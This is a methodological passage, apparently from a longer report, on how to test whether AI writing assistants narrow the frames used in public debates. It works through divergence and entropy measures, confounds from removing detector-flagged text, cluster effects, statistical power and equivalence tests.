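A fall in divergence from the assistants' frames doesn't prove that assistants caused it. Suppose nobody uses an assistant, but the most common frame's share grows from 0.30 to 0.39 through ordinary consolidation and the other frames shrink in proportion. The divergence then falls from 0.117 to 0.079, almost exactly as much as when assistants wrote a fifth of the texts. Assistants learn from what people write, so the frame they use most will often be one that would have become dominant anyway.

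The test is therefore most informative when assistants favor a frame that few people used at first. If such frames become more common across many issues, ordinary consolidation is a poor explanation. Researchers should record which frames assistants favor in the first days of each debate, before anyone can know which frame will dominate.

The revised student essays have the same problem. Inoshita and colleagues found that the revised essays' average scores were 2.3 to 3.2 times as far from the original essays' averages as from the averages of essays AI wrote alone. But the AI essays had better-connected paragraphs and deeper arguments, and a good human tutor would probably have moved the students' essays in that direction too.

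Combining the direction test with differences in access would help. The *New York Times* forbids AI drafting. If its guest essays moved towards the assistants' frames more slowly than op-eds in papers without such a rule, that would point to assistants as a cause. If they moved equally fast, the result would be harder to interpret, because contributors can break the rule or pick up arguments from other people's AI-written texts.

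Small samples also inflate the divergence. Two samples of 50 texts from the same five-frame debate will have an average divergence of about 0.02, half the change in the first example, even though their true shares are identical. The error grows as samples shrink, so a debate that produces fewer texts each month can seem to be moving away from the assistants when nothing has changed. As with entropy, the researcher should use the same number of texts in every month.

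No published study appears to have run this test on a public debate.

### Removing AI-written texts

If a debate has moved towards the assistants' frames, a researcher can run a detector on the texts, remove those it flags, and calculate the divergence again. In the first example, removing the fifth of the texts that assistants wrote would return the shares to 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, so the whole shift would have come from those texts. If the first frame still had a share of 0.35 among the remaining texts, people would also have moved towards it in their own writing. They may have picked it up from assistants, directly or second-hand, though ordinary consolidation could have had the same effect.

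Detectors miss some AI text, and the missed text can make it look as if assistants have influenced people. If assistants wrote 20 of every 100 texts and a detector finds 80% of those, it removes 16 and misses 4, so assistants still wrote about 5% of the 84 that remain. The first frame's share would then be 0.32 instead of 0.30, even if no person had changed their mind. The researcher can estimate the effect of the missed texts from the detector's known error rate and subtract it.

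Removing flagged texts can also remove frames that people chose themselves. If a contributor asked an assistant only to polish the sentences, the researcher will wrongly attribute the contributor's frame to the assistant. People who care about efficiency may also be more likely to use assistants, so the efficiency frame would be less common in the remaining texts even if assistants had influenced nobody.

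Some writing software, including the software Padmakumar and He used, records which words a person typed and which came from a model. Researchers could use these records to check whether a frame was in the draft before the writer asked for help.

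## How large a narrowing could be detected

A study that compares debates from before and after 2022 can easily miss a real narrowing. Suppose assistants have cut the effective number of frames in new debates by 7%, and a researcher compares 20 older issues with 20 recent ones. If issues vary as much as this section assumes, the researcher has only about an 11% chance of a statistically significant result.

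That chance is the study's statistical power, the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The smallest effect that meets this standard, called the smallest detectable effect, is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

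### Counting issues instead of texts

Entropy calculated from a sample of m texts has a standard error of about

SE(H) = √((Σ p (ln p)² − H²) / m)

When the frame shares in the debate over AI-written op-eds are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, a sample of 200 op-eds gives an estimate of the debate's range with a standard error of 0.024 nats. With the later shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the standard error is 0.062 nats. So 200 op-eds are enough to measure the range of one debate quite precisely.

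But the researcher wants to know about new debates in general, and these differ in subject, participants and news. Suppose the entropy of year-old debates varies between issues with a standard deviation of 0.30 nats. A sampling error of 0.06 nats raises the standard deviation of the measured values only to √(0.30² + 0.06²) = 0.306 nats. Coding every op-ed printed on each issue would barely reduce it, to 0.300 nats.

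Spreading the same number of op-eds over more issues makes much smaller differences detectable. With 4,000 op-eds from each era, the smallest detectable difference is 0.27 nats if they cover 20 issues, with 200 op-eds on each, and 0.14 nats if they cover 80 issues, with 50 on each. The smaller samples per issue bias the entropy estimates downwards, but by a similar amount in both eras.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study patients in clinics or students in classes. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that when members of a cluster are very alike, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters. *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy influences cognitive* gives the usual correction, which divides the sample size by

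design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the size of each cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. In that trial, 396 students in 33 tutorial groups, with an assumed ICC of 0.05, counted as about 255 independent students. The reduction would be larger for debates. If the economic frame appears in 20% of op-eds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between issues, the ICC is 0.14. The 4,000 op-eds on 20 issues then count as about 138 independent op-eds.

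Larger clusters can't make up for having too few clusters. According to *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number*, a trial with 20 clusters in each arm can't reach 80% power for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if the ICC is above about 0.06, however large the clusters are. Experiments on language have a similar limit because their results have to generalize to other words as well as to other people. In simulations for *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), power stayed below 60% with 20 items, even with 96 participants.

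Liu found this mistake in the original Reddit study. One analysis appeared to have 62,240 observations of authors' similarity to their group, but each author had been given the group's monthly value, so the real sample was 84 months. When Liu repeated the analysis with a measure that varied between authors, and with standard errors that allowed for only 84 different months of exposure, none of the results was significant.

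### How many issues a study needs

With n issues in each era and a standard deviation of s between issues, the smallest detectable difference is about

2.8 · s · √(2/n)

The value of 0.30 for s is an assumption. If the average debate has an entropy of 1.5 nats after a year, this value means that about two thirds of debates have between 3.3 and 6.0 effective frames. The table also shows the results if s is half as large.

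| Issues in each era | Smallest detectable fall, s = 0.30 | Fall in effective number of frames | Smallest detectable fall, s = 0.15 | Fall in effective number of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 nats | 23% | 0.13 nats | 12% |
| 50 | 0.17 nats | 15% | 0.08 nats | 8% |
| 100 | 0.12 nats | 11% | 0.06 nats | 6% |
| 300 | 0.07 nats | 7% | 0.03 nats | 3% |

In the earlier example where assistants wrote a fifth of the texts and preferred the most common frame, entropy fell by 0.07 nats. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 300 issues in each era, or about 75 if s is 0.15. Halving s always cuts the number of issues needed to a quarter.

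There may not be 300 suitable issues. Only issues that began between 2023 and 2025 were a year old by December 2026, so about two suitable issues would have had to arise every week. Lowering the attention threshold would add issues, but they would have few texts. At a threshold of 0.5%, an issue that just qualifies has ten texts in a month with 2,000 opinion pieces.

Older issues are easier to add than recent ones, but they help only up to a point. With 50 recent issues and 50 older ones, the smallest detectable fall is 0.17 nats. Increasing the older issues to 200 lowers it to 0.13, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.12.

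### Replacing the assumed variation with data

No published figure for s seems to exist. Any estimate should use the same kind of source for every issue, so that differences between sources don't add to the variation. It also needs a single codebook because, as Boydstun and colleagues point out in their comparison of diversity measures, category definitions must stay the same within a study. Their own data can't be used to estimate s because they cover how attention is spread across issues, not how frames vary between issues.

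The Media Frames Corpus meets both requirements, but Card and colleagues covered only three issues, and Boydstun and colleagues planned for five. A standard deviation of 0.30 estimated from three issues would have a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.9, compared with 0.24 to 0.40 if it were estimated from 30. Card and colleagues also chose their issues partly because they expected diverse framing, so the variation among them may be smaller than the variation among issues in general.

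A classifier could cover more issues. Kwak and colleagues used keywords to find *New York Times* articles on particular issues and tracked their frames by month. A researcher could do the same for every issue that emerged between 2000 and 2017 and calculate each one's entropy after a year. But the classifier's errors would add to the variation, and they can be large. In an example from *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025), a model assigned crime, policy and security frames to an article about banning gun sales to people on the no-fly list, while the reference labels were political and health.

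For arguments, Kim and colleagues come closer to an estimate. Counting all the human writers in each of 195 *Times* debates, they report an average unique rate of 61.9%, with a 95% interval of 57.5% to 66.2%. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 31 points between debates, so comparing 100 debates from each era could detect a drop of about 12 points.

Much of this variation is probably noise, because a typical debate had only about five writers. If every debate had ten equally common arguments, the unique rate among five essays would still have a standard deviation of 26 points by chance alone. Real differences between debates would then have a standard deviation of about 17 points (√(31² − 26²)). Adding essays to each debate would therefore help a lot in a study with five per debate, but hardly at all in one with 200.

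Underestimating s can leave a study with too little power. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives the example of a trial planned for 80% power with an ICC of 0.005. If the true ICC is 0.01, power falls to 70.8% with five clusters in each arm but only to 77.7% with 20. A study of debates is more sensitive to such an error because nearly all its variation lies between issues. With 100 issues per era, the power to detect a fall of 0.12 nats drops from 80% to about 56% if s is 0.40 instead of 0.30.

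### The power of the Reddit study

Liu had six million comments but only 84 monthly values for each group. The corrected analysis had 80% power to detect a shift of 0.49 standard deviations (SD) among right-wing users in r/AskConservatives. It would probably have detected a shift as large as the 0.96 SD that the original measure showed.

The comparison between right and left was much less sensitive, with a smallest detectable difference of 3.5 SD, because it subtracts one noisy series from another and estimates a separate earlier trend for each. The original measure put the difference at 2.38 SD. The two measures have different scales, but if the true difference on the corrected measure were 2.38 SD, the analysis would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. The corrected estimate of 0.04 SD is therefore weak evidence that the two sides changed equally.

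The study design also produced false alarms in 10–15% of Liu and Shu's simulations with no real change, instead of the intended 5%. With 84 months of data, the usual correction for correlation between months left the confidence intervals too narrow. Liu and Shu therefore regard a p-value near 0.02 from this design as weak evidence, even when the similarity measure is sound.

These false alarms imply that the true standard errors are roughly 20–35% larger than the reported ones. If the same is true for a single group's shift, the smallest detectable shift rises from 0.49 SD to about 0.6 or 0.7 SD. A researcher can correct the test by running it on simulated series with no effect and setting the threshold so that only 5% of them exceed it. Here that threshold would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96.

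Significant results are less reliable when a study has both low power and a high false-alarm rate than when it has only one of these problems. Suppose researchers study 100 forums, and assistants have changed 20 of them. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, they would get 20 significant results, of which 16 would be real. With 30% power and a 12.5% false-alarm rate, they would get 16, of which only 6 would be real.

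*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) explains that studies with too little data are more likely to overestimate an effect or get its direction wrong. With 20 issues in each era and an s of 0.30, an estimate has to reach 0.19 nats to be significant. If the true fall is 0.07 nats, every significant estimate of a narrowing will be at least 2.6 times too large, and about 3% of all significant results will show a widening.

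### What a null result excludes

A study can find no significant difference even if debate has narrowed. Suppose a study with 20 issues per era finds no difference in average entropy. The 95% interval would still extend 0.19 nats on either side of zero. This rules out an additional narrowing of more than about 17% in the effective number of frames, but a narrowing of 7% or even 15% remains possible.

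A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. The test requires stating in advance the smallest narrowing that would matter, called the smallest effect of interest. Suppose it is 0.10 nats, or about a tenth of the effective number of frames. If the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.10 and 0.10, the researcher can conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that any effect is smaller than 0.10 nats.

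With s at 0.30 and no true effect, a study needs about 155 issues in each era to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard. With 100 issues per era, an estimated fall of 0.04 nats would have a 90% interval from −0.11 to 0.03. Because this interval includes zero and extends below −0.10, the study would neither show a narrowing nor rule out one large enough to matter.

Setting the limit at 0.10 is a judgment about how much narrowing would be harmful, and it is better to make it before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a researcher who wants a null result can pick a limit just outside the interval. Liu instead compared the new interval with the size of the original effect, and notes that a formal equivalence test would have needed a limit fixed in advance.

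Even if a study passed an equivalence test, the result would apply only to the average of the chosen measure. That average can stay the same while assistants narrow some debates and widen others, and a measure of broad frames can miss a loss of arguments within them.

### Designs that need fewer issues

A debate that is wide-ranging in its first month is probably still fairly wide-ranging a year later. If entropy in the first month and entropy a year later have a correlation of 0.7, including the first month's value in the regression roughly halves the number of issues needed. But if assistants narrow debates from the first day, this adjustment removes part of their effect from the estimate.

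Staggered access, where some outlets or countries get an assistant before others, gives a larger gain because the researcher can compare texts on the same issue at the same time. Differences between issues then cancel out, and the detectable effect depends on how much the gap between the two groups varies from issue to issue. If the standard deviation of that gap is 0.10 nats, a study of 20 issues can detect an effect of 0.06 nats. The number of texts matters again here, because with 200 from each group on each issue, sampling error alone accounts for 0.03 to 0.09 nats of that variation.

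A study can detect a smaller narrowing if it uses several rollouts on different dates instead of one. Liu and Shu could detect the effect of political events on similarity partly because they averaged over 30 events, which reduced the influence of chance movements around any one date. ChatGPT was released only once, so a study of its release alone can't average out chance movements in this way.

Following the same authors over time removes stable differences between writers. If authors' earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, a panel needs a fifth as many authors as each of two separate samples would. Liu's author-level analysis detected shifts of only 0.06 to 0.09 SD, though these are SDs of a different measure from the monthly one. But if all the authors respond to the same news, adding more authors doesn't average out its effect.

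The direction test, which checks whether debates move towards the frames that assistants suggest, avoids the problem of opposite effects offsetting each other. If issues were split evenly between the two earlier examples, in which assistants preferred either the most common frame or the rarest, entropy would fall by an average of only 0.01 nats. Detecting that would take about 14,000 issues per era. Divergence from the assistants' frames, by contrast, would fall by an average of 0.07. The number of issues needed to detect that fall depends on how much the change in divergence varies between issues, which nobody has measured.

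A researcher who runs eight independent tests at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by eight corrects for this, but each test then needs about 60% more issues to keep its power. The researcher can avoid needing those extra issues by choosing one main measure, one issue age and one analysis beforehand, and can still report other results as exploratory.

**Simulated data with a known effect.** Liu and Shu used simulated series without an effect to count false alarms. Adding an effect of known size also reveals the study's power, without any need to assume a value for s:

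1. Code a set of issues from before 2022 and draw two groups from them at random.
2. In one group, replace a fifth of the texts on each issue with texts that assistants wrote.
3. Run the complete analysis, including the coding and all corrections.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the analysis finds a narrowing.

Running the simulation without the second step gives the false-alarm rate. The simulation also accounts for coding errors and small samples, which the simple formula leaves out. The researcher, rather than an assistant, should choose the frames for the added texts, because current assistants may favour the frames that won the older debates.

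### Limits that better design cannot remove

Some of the necessary records no longer exist. Liu could study Reddit because an outside archive, Arctic Shift, had saved the comments. If nobody saved a newspaper's reader comments or the op-eds it rejected in 2014, no later study can include them. Unsaved suggestions that assistants made in the first days of a debate in 2023 are also lost, because companies have since replaced those models. Researchers can start saving such material for future issues.

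Comparison groups are also disappearing. Once nearly everyone has access to an assistant, researchers can only compare heavier users with lighter ones. If 90% of the writers in one group use assistants and 80% in the other do, the difference between the groups is only about a tenth of the full effect. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many issues. Even writers who never use assistants are exposed to their influence, because they read what others have written with them.

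A comparison of debates from before and after 2022 includes many issues but only two eras. Suppose the average entropy of new debates varies between eras with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, for reasons unrelated to assistants. The smallest detectable effect of assistants would be about 0.20 nats, even with an unlimited number of issues. Dividing 2012–2019 into two-year periods would roughly show how much eras vary, but four periods are too few for a precise estimate.
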